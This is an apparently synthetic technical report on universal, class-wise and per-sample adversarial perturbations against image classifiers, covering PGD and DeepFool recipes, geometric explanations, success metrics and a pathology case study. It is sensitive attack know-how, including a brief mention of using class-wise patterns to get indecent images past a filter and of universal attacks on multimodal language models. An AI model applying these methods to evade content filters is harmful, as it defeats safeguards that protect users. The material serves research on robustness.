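# Universal versus per-sample adversarial perturbations and their transfer across images

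## What are universal, class-wise and per-sample perturbations?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes an image classifier assign a wrong label. A classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts images into fixed classes such as "violin" or "school bus". An attacker can compute a per-sample perturbation for one image, a class-wise perturbation for all images of one class, or a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) for images in general.

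In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently discovered an effective way to compute such changes for linear models and neural networks, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology guide (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Each of those early perturbations was computed for a single image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) then showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed pattern could change a network's label on most natural images.

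### Pixels, logits and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a vector of numbers, x. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, x has 150,528 entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each between 0 and 255. A perturbation δ is a vector of the same length that the attacker adds to x. The network's last layer then computes one score per class, called a logit, for x + δ. The predicted label, written C(x + δ), is the class with the highest logit, so the network makes an error whenever a wrong class scores higher than the right one, even by a small margin.

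The size of δ must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could replace the image with a different one. This limit is the budget ε, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, a pixel with the values (120, 64, 200) may end up anywhere between (110, 54, 190) and (130, 74, 210), and every other pixel may change by as much. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it across the image.

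Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 2,000. Both are about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image in their test set (roughly 250 and 50,000), but they allow different perturbations. On a 224-by-224 image, the ℓ2 budget allows a change of about 5 to every value, or a change of 255 to only about 61 values. A perturbation that changes every value by 10 has an ℓ2 norm of almost 3,900, nearly twice the ℓ2 budget.

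Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of "8/255" means 8 levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Budgets also vary with the dataset. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) uses 10/255 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), 16/255 on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and 0.3, or about 76 levels, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Comparing two kinds of perturbation is of little use unless the norm, budget and data match.

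### Fitting a perturbation to one image

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a label t that the attacker picked in advance. Both usually use a loss L(x + δ, y), which is large when the model gives the label y a low probability. An untargeted attacker sets y to the true label and increases the loss, and a targeted attacker sets y to t and decreases it.

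The standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark attack. It requires full access to the model. For an untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
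3. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any entry of δ that now exceeds ε (the "projection"), and return to step 2 until the loss levels off.

Each round replaces δ with clip(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε). For example, *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used seven rounds, with a budget ε of 8 levels and a step α of 2.5ε/7, or about 2.9 levels. Without clipping, seven such steps in one direction would change a pixel value by 20 levels, but clipping limits the change to 8.

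A per-sample perturbation found by PGD is one of many that work about equally well on that image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were close together, but the perturbations were far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another.

In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label a classifier gives an image. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and steps to the nearest boundary between two labels.

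### One image, one class or every image

The recipe above can also produce one δ for a group of images. The attacker adds the same δ to every image in the group, averages the loss over them, and follows the gradient of the average. The three kinds of perturbation differ in the choice of group. The table gives the untargeted problem for each kind, all with the limit ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the number of perturbations for a set the size of ImageNet's validation set, which has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes.

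| Kind | Problem | Images sharing one δ | Number of perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-sample | For each image i, choose δᵢ to maximise L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) | 1 | 50,000 |
| Class-wise | For each class j, choose δⱼ to maximise the average of L(x + δⱼ, j) over the images of class j | 50 | 1,000 |
| Universal | Choose δ to maximise the average of L(x + δ, y) over all images | 50,000 | 1 |

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) write that the "only technical difference" between universal and standard (per-sample) perturbations is that a universal perturbation uses the same δ for multiple images. They compute both kinds with PGD towards a chosen target, so that only universality varies. They also vary the group size, fitting perturbations to between 1 and 256 images.

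It follows from the definitions that, at a given budget, the best per-sample attack on a set of images is at least as strong as the best class-wise attack, which is at least as strong as the best universal one. Class-wise patterns can match the average loss of any universal pattern because the attacker can use that pattern for every class. Similarly, per-sample perturbations can match any set of class-wise ones because the attacker can give every image the pattern for its class. The size of the gaps has to be measured by experiment, and a poor search can miss the best solution.

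In its original form the universal problem is about labels. *FG-UAP* (2022), *FG-UAP* (2022)

 being short for "feature-gathering universal adversarial perturbation", states it as maximising the probability that C(x + δ) differs from C(x). A count of changed labels gives PGD nothing to climb, because a tiny change to δ nearly always leaves the count where it was. The loss stands in for it. A universal or class-wise pattern must also work on images that played no part in the fitting, a demand that does not arise for a per-sample perturbation. No fixed success rate makes a pattern universal; Park and colleagues leave the cutoff to context.

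An attacker who uses a class-wise perturbation must know the true class of the image. Benz and colleagues conclude that such perturbations cannot serve as attacks in practice, and use them to train more robust models. Their conclusion is a little too strong, since someone who supplies an image generally knows what it shows. Gupta and colleagues describe another use, in which an attacker adds the perturbation for class j to every image, whatever its class, to stop the model from predicting j. This could, for instance, get indecent pictures past a filter.

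The class-wise objective does not limit the effect on other classes, and Benz and colleagues report that their class-wise patterns are still very effective against them. An attacker who wants to spare the other classes has to add a term to the objective. *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Benz, 2020) does this to attack one source class while limiting the effect on the rest.

Terms for these perturbations vary between papers. Per-sample perturbations are also called "image-dependent" or "per-instance". Class terms are more confusing because they can refer to the class an image comes from or to the class the attacker wants the model to predict. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses "category-specific" for patterns that each push images of all kinds towards one target category, and Mahmood (2025) uses "label-wise" in much the same way in *Compositional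 Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations*. Such patterns are targeted universal perturbations. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) also uses "sample-wise" and "class-wise", but for noise added to training data to keep models from learning from it. In this report, "class-wise" always refers to the source class, the true class of the images that share the pattern.

### Transfer to other images and to other models

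An adversarial perturbation can transfer across images or across models. Suppose an attacker fits a perturbation to a photograph of a violin, using one particular network. If adding the same perturbation to a photograph of a dog makes that network err, this is image transfer, with the violin photograph as the donor and the dog photograph as the recipient. If the perturbed violin photograph makes a different network err, this is model transfer.

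Transfer across images and transfer across networks don't imply each other. A perturbation could depend closely on the violin image and still fool several networks, if they process the image in similar ways. It could also fool one network on every image but have no effect on a second network.

Many papers use "transfer" alone, mostly to mean transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues use "transferability" in that sense, and so do Park and colleagues when they measure how often an independently trained network assigns a perturbed image its target label. In the title of *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), "universality" refers to images and "transferable" to models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished between transfer across images and transfer across models from the start, and called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they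 worked, to some extent, across both.

### Counting successes

Three measures are common, and they can give different figures for the same images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, regardless of the true label. The error rate is the share of perturbed images whose predicted label is wrong. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that receive the target label t.

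The first two come apart because classifiers make mistakes without any help. Changing the label of an image that the model already gets wrong may even put it right, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. Take 100 images, of which a model labels 80 correctly before the attack:

| Label before | Label after | Images | Fooled? | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 50 | Yes | Yes |
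| Right | Right | 30 | No | No |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | 12 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Right | 3 | Yes | No |

The fooling rate is 58% and the error rate is 67%. Counting only the images that the model had labelled correctly gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

Now suppose the attacker was aiming for "bird", 10 of the 100 images show birds, and the model labels 44 perturbed images "bird", 9 of them real birds. The targeted success rate over all images is 44%. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, leave out images that already belong to the target class, which gives 35 out of 90 in this example, or 39%. Without this exclusion, a perturbation that did nothing would have a success rate of about 10% against an accurate model with ten equally common classes.

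Random noise also changes some labels, so the baseline fooling rate is above zero. Gupta and colleagues put it at 8–10% for a random perturbation.

It is often impossible to convert one measure into another. Benz and colleagues report that a universal perturbation cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image network, from 76.5% to 6.6% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. The error rate is therefore 93.4%. The network's predictions must have changed on at least 69.9% of the images, but the fooling rate could be anywhere from 69.9% to 100%, depending on how the perturbation affected images the network had already misclassified.

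## How is one pattern found that fools many images, and why does it exist?

There are two main ways to search for a universal perturbation. The older method adds up small per-sample perturbations, each of which moves one image out of its class. The newer method follows the gradient of the average loss across images, and is faster and more effective. Either method can succeed only if the class boundaries around very different images have something in common, and several groups have tried to work out what that is.

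### Adding up small pushes

The original algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues takes a set X of images, a budget and a desired fooling rate, and starts with an empty pattern, v = 0. It then runs as follows:

1. Take the next image x in X and compare the network's labels for x and x + v. If they differ, v already fools this image, so move on.
2. If they are the same, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra push r, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that gives x + v + r a new label.
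3. Add r to v.
4. Project v back to the budget, which means clipping each value for an ℓ∞ budget, or shrinking the whole vector for an ℓ2 budget.
5. After a full pass over X, measure the fooling rate on X. Stop if it has reached the desired level, and otherwise start another pass.

A toy case with two-pixel images shows how this works and how it can fail. Let v = (a, b), and suppose that image 1 changes its label once a reaches 3, image 2 once b reaches 4, and image 3 once a + b reaches 6. The algorithm first adds (3, 0) to fool image 1, then (0, 4) to fool image 2. The result, (3, 4), also fools image 3. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4, the algorithm stops there. With a budget of 3.5, clipping turns v into (3, 3.5), which fools images 1 and 3 but not image 2. On every later pass the algorithm raises b to 4 and clips it again, so it never stops if the desired fooling rate is 100%.

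*Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025), which uses financial and network data instead of images, describes the same weakness, in which the pattern oscillates because different samples pull it in conflicting directions.

The result also depends on the order of the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images in X five times and obtained five patterns for GoogLeNet, an image network. The patterns looked alike, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so as vectors they were nearly perpendicular. A network therefore has many universal perturbations, and the algorithm finds one of them without looking for the smallest.

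### Following the average gradient

Shafahi and colleagues replaced DeepFool with PGD, which they used to maximise the average loss directly. They computed each step from the gradient averaged over a small random batch of images.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label. It has no upper limit, so an attacker could raise the average loss a long way by driving p towards zero on a few images that the pattern already fools. This does not matter when there is only one image. To prevent it across many images, Shafahi and colleagues cap each image's loss at a value β. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, set β to 9, so pushing p below about 1 in 8,100 gains nothing. They use steps of one level, batches of 250 and 20 passes over 10,000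 images, for a total of 800 updates.

Shafahi and colleagues found that their method was 13 times faster than the original and cut the accuracy of several ImageNet networks to below 20%. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 8 levels, it cut a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.8%. When they used the raw gradient instead of its sign, accuracy fell only to 42.6%.

Taking the sign, however, discards the gradient's size, as Liu and colleagues show. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is 0.70 in one batch and −0.01 in the next. The two steps have the same length and cancel out, although the combined gradient clearly points towards raising the value. This happens often with universal patterns because different images give such different gradients. Larger batches give steadier gradients, but batches beyond a certain size produce patterns that work less well on new images. Liu and colleagues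 instead take a series of trial steps on very small batches, add up the raw gradients, and apply the sign once to the sum. Their fooling rate rose from 93.5% to 98.0% on VGG-16, a widely used network, but stayed at about 91% on GoogLeNet.

Universal patterns can also be found without gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary search, which few had tried for this purpose.

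### How many images the patterns fool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted each pattern to 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the fooling rate ranged from 77.8% on VGG-19 to 93.7% on VGG-F. The rate was almost as high on new images as on the fitted ones, at 78.3% and 78.5% for VGG-16.

Later methods closed most of the remaining gap. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) mainly studies patterns that attack only some classes, but it also applies its method to all classes at once. The table gives fooling rates for the same ℓ∞ budget of 10.

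| Network | Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | – | 92.1% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

A useful pattern can be computed from surprisingly few images. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a pattern that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images. Liu and colleagues got only 16.6% when they repeated this test with the original algorithm, so the exact figure is uncertain. Their own method reached 68.3% from 500 images.

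All of these are convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models in use in 2026. More recent attacks target other kinds of system. *CaptionFool* (2026) describes universal attacks on models that write captions for images. *LAMP* (2026) develops universal patterns for multimodal language models that take several images at once. These patterns are meant to work even when the attacker controls only some of the images and not their order. Rates for such models would not be directly comparable with those in the table, because the models produce captions or written answers rather than a single label that either changes or stays the same.

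The fooled images tend to end up in a few of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with one node per label and an arrow from label i to label j whenever the pattern moved most images of class i to j. The graph had separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows led to one label. The algorithm does not favour any label, so these "dominant labels" come from the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that dominant labels take up large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many places, but they did not test this.

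### Boundaries that face the same way

The smallest perturbation r(x) that changes the label of an image x leads from x to the nearest point on the decision boundary. It is therefore normal (perpendicular) to the boundary at that point, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation near x.

These normals must be related across images. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would be about as long as a random vector that fools the same images. In a space of d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random vector's length lies along any given normal, so the vector has to be roughly √d times as long as r(x) to cross the boundary. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the necessary length at about 20,000. Since √d is about 388 for a 224-by-224 image, this implies that the nearest boundary is about 52 away. Their universal pattern had a length of only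 2,000 but fooled 85% of images on CaffeNet, another early network, where random vectors of that length fooled 10%.

The singular values of a matrix N show how closely the normals to the decision boundary align across images. Each column of N is the normal r(x) for one of many validation images, scaled to length 1. If n normals all point the same way, the first singular value is √n and the rest are zero, while if they are all perpendicular, all n singular values are 1. For CaffeNet the singular values fell off quickly, while those of a matrix of random directions fell off slowly. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

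Such a subspace makes a shared perturbation possible because an attacker can confine the perturbation to directions in which boundaries lie nearby. A random vector within a subspace of m dimensions has about 1/√m of its length along any given normal in that subspace, compared with 1/√d for a random vector in the full space. For m = 100, the fraction rises from 1/388 to 1/10. A random vector of length 2,000 drawn from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled nearly 38% of images that weren't used to compute those singular vectors. The algorithm for finding universal perturbations does much better because it selects a good direction within the subspace.

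### Boundaries that curve the same way

Shared normals explain only part of the effect. Two images can lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a vector that pushes one across it may push the other directly away from it. With a linear classifier and two equally common classes, every image can be fooled by moving it along the same line, but the two classes must move in opposite directions, so any fixed vector along that line fools only half of the images.

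Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) made this precise in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. Suppose that each image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, that the boundaries are flat, and that all their normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then there is a vector of length √(e·m)/δ such that, for at least a share 1 − δ of the images, either adding or subtracting it changes the label. With m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the length is 82. For a boundary distance of 52, it is about 4,300, more than twice the budget at which the original algorithm fooled over 80% of images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the length needed, but it leaves much of the networks' weakness unexplained.

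The paper attributes the rest to curvature. A flat slice through the space of images can contain x, the direction of r(x), and a second direction v at right angles to it. If the boundary is a straight line in this slice, moving from x along v never reaches it. But suppose the boundary bends around x, so that the region with x's label fits inside a circle of radius R that touches the boundary at its nearest point. If the distance from x to that point is 1, then by Pythagoras's theorem, moving along v leaves the circle after a distance of √(2R − 1), which is about 4.4 for R = 10. This distance is the same in both directions along v, so the problem of pushing some images the wrong way disappears.

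If many images share directions in which the boundary bends like this, one vector can fool most of them. When the curvature is κ = 1/R and these directions form an m-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation provably exists with a length of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ. Stronger curvature and a larger subspace both shorten the pattern, whereas in the flat case a larger subspace makes the bound worse.

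They tested the idea on LeNet, a small network, with CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how the boundary bends. They then averaged these matrices and built their subspace from the directions with the strongest positive curvature. Random vectors from it fooled nearly 85% of new images, about as many as the original algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 training images to do this. Vectors drawn from the subspace of normals fooled fewer images.

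Slices through CaffeNet's boundaries support the same explanation. The boundary was strongly curved in the direction of a universal perturbation from the original algorithm, which does not use curvature, and almost flat in random directions. The subspace also explains why there are so many universal patterns, and why training a network on a few of them leaves others that still fool it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, gives boundaries with a lower average curvature.

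The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and the full test of the subspace used one small network. Together, these results are good evidence that shared curvature can produce strong universal patterns, but they don't show that every universal pattern works this way.

### Patterns from a few dozen images

If the useful directions are few and shared, a small sample should be enough to find them. Two methods do this by computing singular vectors, but they use different matrices.

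Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, attack a hidden layer of the network and ignore its final labels. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the layer's output is approximately J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to each pixel value. They look for the single δ that makes this change as large as possible over a batch of 64 images, so that the later layers receive badly distorted input. The full matrix for one layer of VGG-19 would take up about 30 terabytes, so they use an iterative method that only needs products of the matrix with a vector.

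With an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the best patterns from this method fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the 50,000 validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. As few as 16 images were enough to find a pattern with a 56% fooling rate on VGG-19. Layers near the input tended to give the best patterns, many of which look like repeated edges and may disrupt the network's detection of edges. A large distortion in a layer does not guarantee a high fooling rate. On VGG-16, the layer with a singular value of 6,283 gave a rate of 50%, while one with a value of 1,166 gave 52%. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many entries of the image the pattern may change.

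In *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) compute a per-sample perturbation for each of 64 images, scale them all to length 1, stack them in a matrix, and take its first singular vector as the universal direction. With DeepFool as the per-sample attack, this is the same kind of matrix as N above, but they use only the first singular vector, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector from the first 100.

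They also prove a limit on how far the fooling rate can drop when one shared pattern replaces the per-sample perturbations. Let λ be the average squared cosine of the angle between the per-sample perturbations and the shared direction, so that λ = 1 if they all lie along one line. Under an assumption about the shape of the boundary, the universal fooling rate is at least the per-sample rate minus (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²), if the attacker makes the pattern 1/δ times as long as the longest per-sample perturbation. For example, if λ = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and the per-sample fooling rate is 95%, a pattern twice as long as the longest per-sample perturbation fools at least about 82% of images. When λ is small, the bound is too low to be useful.

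As with flat boundaries, the proof allows the attacker to add the pattern to some images and subtract it from others. A universal perturbation has one fixed sign, so the proof guarantees only that the better of the two signs fools at least half the original share of images, or about 41% in this example.

At 4% of the average image norm, the patterns of Kamath and colleagues fooled only 9% to 13% of ImageNet images, close to the 10% that random vectors achieved on CaffeNet at the same relative size. At 14% of the norm, the rates were 24% to 38%. The original algorithm did about equally well when it was limited to the same 64 images. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method of Khrulkov and Oseledets is stronger. Their result still shows that even a simple combination of per-sample directions can fool other images if the perturbation is large enough.

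### Directions that the network needs

The geometry describes which directions are dangerous but doesn't explain why a network has them. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, argue that they are the directions the network uses to tell classes apart.

One study extended the curvature analysis by computing separate directions for each class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding one such direction, which looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, made the network classify pictures of deer and other things as "frog". Another direction made it classify frogs as something else. The "frog" score changed in much the same way whatever the image. It was approximately the sum of two terms, one that depends only on how much of the stripe pattern is present and one that depends on everything else in the image. With a score of this form, a perturbation that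 raises the score for one image raises it by a similar amount for others, so the same perturbation can fool many images.

This also offers another explanation of the dominant labels. If a direction counts as evidence for one class, a pattern along it should send all kinds of images to that class, whatever the size of the class's region. Jetley and colleagues looked for directions tied to particular classes, so the link to a class is unsurprising, but it is surprising how little the effect depended on the image.

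One experiment tested whether networks rely on these directions for ordinary images by removing everything else from the images. In many cases, the network kept most of its accuracy with only a small number of the most curved directions, while the same number of the flattest directions was of little use. Per-sample and universal perturbations were also concentrated in the directions that mattered most for accuracy. DeepFool needed much larger perturbations when confined to subspaces that were of little use for classification.

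Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded from their curvature analysis that robust classifiers should suppress the shared curved directions. Jetley and colleagues reply that a network cannot lose these directions without also losing accuracy. To test this, they removed fine detail from images by shrinking them from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, classified them. The fooling rate of ready-made DeepFool perturbations fell from 100% to 42%, but accuracy also fell, from 57.8% to 48.1%. Making the perturbations ten times as long, which was still only about 1.5% of the image norm, raised the fooling rate back to 88%.

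The experiment supports the authors' argument about networks already trained in the ordinary way. A network trained differently might learn to classify using other directions, and the authors think real progress would require a more sophisticated use of features.

### Patterns for chosen classes

To make a class-wise perturbation, the attacker draws every batch from one class. Gupta and colleagues' method uses no images. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), it exploits a network's decision boundaries being close to linear.

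Making a pattern fool a model on chosen classes is easier than keeping it from affecting the others. Zhang and colleagues fitted a pattern to five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Accuracy on those five fell by 63 percentage points, to 2%, but accuracy on the other 95 also fell, by 54 points. They leave the reason open. Shared boundary directions would explain it, since a pattern that exploits them would also affect classes it wasn't fitted to.

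The solution is to take half of each batch from the classes under attack and half from the rest, and to give each half its own loss. For an attacked image, the loss is the gap between the logit of the original label and the highest other logit. It stops counting once the image is fooled, so the attack doesn't overwhelm the loss for the other half. That second loss is ordinary cross-entropy, used to preserve the predictions for the remaining classes. With this change, accuracy fell by 49 points on the five attacked classes and by 17 on the others.

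The separation works better for some classes than for others. On ImageNet, with a budget of 15, a pattern against three kinds of aircraft lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by 79 points on those classes and by 16 on everything else. A pattern against "space objects" on VGG-16 achieved almost no separation, lowering accuracy by 20 points on the targeted classes and by 18.5 on the rest.

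## How much more error does a perturbation cause when it is fitted to one image?

The best per-sample perturbation always does at least as well on the image it was made for as any shared pattern within the same budget. Its advantage varies widely. It was 14 percentage points over a universal pattern in a 2025 study of tissue images, and more than 43 points over a shared pattern in a 2026 study of detectors for AI-generated images. This variation comes partly from the models and partly from the experimental setups.

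### Why the order is fixed

Take a set of images and a budget. Let eᵢ(δ) be 1 if the model mislabels image i after the attacker adds δ, and 0 otherwise. With perfect optimisation, the attacks cause these numbers of errors, where every δ must stay within the budget:

- Universal: U = the maximum, over one δ, of the sum of eᵢ(δ) over all images.
- Class-wise: K = for each class j, the maximum, over one δⱼ, of the sum of eᵢ(δⱼ) over the images of that class, added up over the classes.
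- Per-sample: P = for each image i, the maximum of eᵢ(δᵢ), added up over the images.

As with the average loss, the attacker can always reuse a more widely shared perturbation. The best universal perturbation is also a candidate for every class, so K ≥ U, and the best perturbation for a class is also a candidate for each image in it, so P ≥ K.

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, proved the corresponding result for the average loss of universal and per-sample attacks. They also extended it to groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 images and so on, each sharing one pattern. Every time the group size doubles, the highest loss the attacker can reach stays the same or falls, because each larger group combines two whole smaller ones. The proof doesn't establish whether a pattern shared by 50 images of violins can reach a higher loss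 than one shared by 50 assorted photographs.

A model that classifies two-pixel images illustrates the ordering. It labels an image A if its score, x₁ + x₂, is positive and B if the score is negative. Each pixel may change by at most 1, so a perturbation can move the score by at most 2. Four images score +3, +1, −1 and −3, and the model labels all of them correctly. The table gives their scores after each attack.

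| Score before | Per-sample | Class-wise | Universal, δ = (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 (error) | −1 (error) | −1 (error) |
| −1 | +1 (error) | +1 (error) | −3 |
| −3 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Errors | 2 | 2 | 1 |

No universal pattern can do better, because the images at +3 and −3 are too far from the decision boundary to flip and the other two need changes in opposite directions. The universal pattern in the table is also the perturbation that an attacker would compute for the +1 image alone. It flips that image but none of the other three.

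The class-wise patterns match the per-sample ones here because all images of a class have to cross the same boundary in the same direction. When a class has two boundaries, per-sample perturbations can do better. Suppose a model assigns label A whenever x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and two images of class A have differences of +1 and −1. With the same budget, adding (1, −1) moves the first image to +3, outside the class, but moves the second only to +1. Adding (−1, 1) flips the label of the second image but not the first. Per-sample perturbations can therefore flip both labels, while a class-wise pattern flips at most one.

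We can infer little about the size of the gaps from the ordering. An attacker can take the class-wise pattern that causes the most errors in its own class and add it to every image, so U is at least K/c, where c is the number of classes. U equals this bound in the four-image example, but with 1,000 classes the bound is only K/1,000.

### How an experiment can break the order

The proof assumes that the attacker maximises the same quantity that the experimenter measures. Most attacks maximise cross-entropy, but most papers count errors, and a pattern with higher cross-entropy can cause fewer errors. Suppose a two-class model gives the true labels of two images probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 under one pattern, and 0.2 each under another. The first pattern causes one error with an average cross-entropy of 3.51, and the second causes two errors with an average of only 1.61. A perfect search for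 the highest loss would therefore choose the first pattern, even though it causes fewer errors.

Mummadi and colleagues describe this as a winner-takes-all tendency and, like Shafahi and colleagues, cap the loss. Their cap stops the loss from rising once the true label's probability falls below 0.2. In the example, it lowers the first pattern's average loss to 0.86 and leaves the second's at 1.61, so the search now selects the pattern with two errors. An uncapped loss therefore mainly weakens universal and class-wise attacks.

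A poor search can also reverse the order, as can scoring the patterns on images the attacker did not use to fit them. The tissue study illustrates how these effects combine.

### Nine kinds of tissue

*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of perturbation on UNI2-h, a large network that turns microscope images of tissue into lists of numbers called features. A linear classifier then uses the features to assign each image to one of nine classes, such as fat, smooth muscle or tumour. The training set has 100,000 small images (patches) of 224 by 224 pixels, taken from 86 slides. The test set has 7,180 patches from 50 other patients. Without an attack, the classifier was right 97.37% of the time.

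They fitted a separate perturbation to each patch for the per-sample attack, one to each tissue class for the class-wise attack, and a single one to patches of all nine classes for the universal attack. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| Perturbation | Images used for fitting | Unseen images |
|---|---|---|
| Per-sample | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| Class-wise | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| Universal | 14.10% | 12.27% |

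On the images used for fitting, more specific perturbations caused more error. Using one perturbation per class instead of a universal one raised the error rate by 12.68 points, and using one per patch raised it by only another 1.42. On unseen images the order was reversed. The universal perturbation caused much more error than the class-wise ones, and perturbations fitted to single patches raised the error rate on other patches only from 2.63% to 5.00%.

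The ordering theorem compares attacks on the same images, with each attack chosen for those images. The figure of 95.00% instead measures image transfer, because it describes what happens when an attacker reuses an old per-sample perturbation on an unseen patch. An attacker who wants to fool a new patch would fit a new perturbation to it. Why such transfer fails is a separate question from how strong the perturbations are.

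Attackers would reuse class-wise patterns on new images, so the class-wise result needs more explanation. Using Wang and colleagues' universal pattern for all nine classes would be a valid class-wise attack, and it would leave an accuracy of 12.27% on the test images. The best class-wise patterns would therefore leave 12.27% or less, as long as the class-wise budget is at least as large as the universal one. The search that left 29.80% did not find the best patterns for new images, so its result doesn't show that class-wise patterns are weaker.

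One likely reason is overfitting. Each pattern has so many adjustable values that a search over a limited set of images can exploit details that other images lack. A single class has on average a ninth as many patches as the whole collection, and they are less varied. Accuracy under the class-wise attack was 28 points higher on unseen patches than on fitted ones, as expected from overfitting. The universal pattern did not lose effectiveness on unseen patches in this way. Wang and colleagues fitted it to only 900 patches, 100 per class, and found no significant improvement when they used all 100,000.

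The attacks also had different objectives. The per-sample and class-wise searches maximised the cross-entropy of the linear classifier's predictions. The universal search did not use the labels, and instead minimised the cosine similarity between each patch's features before and after the attack. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it pushes the feature vector towards the opposite direction. This should make the search less likely to produce perturbations that work only for certain patches near the classifier's boundary. The universal search also hid random parts of the input and switched off parts of the network's attention mechanism while computing gradients, to keep the pattern from relying on details of one model.

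The comparison changes the training images, the objective and these precautions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Uncapped cross-entropy probably did little harm here, because the class-wise patterns fooled the model on nearly every patch they were fitted to.

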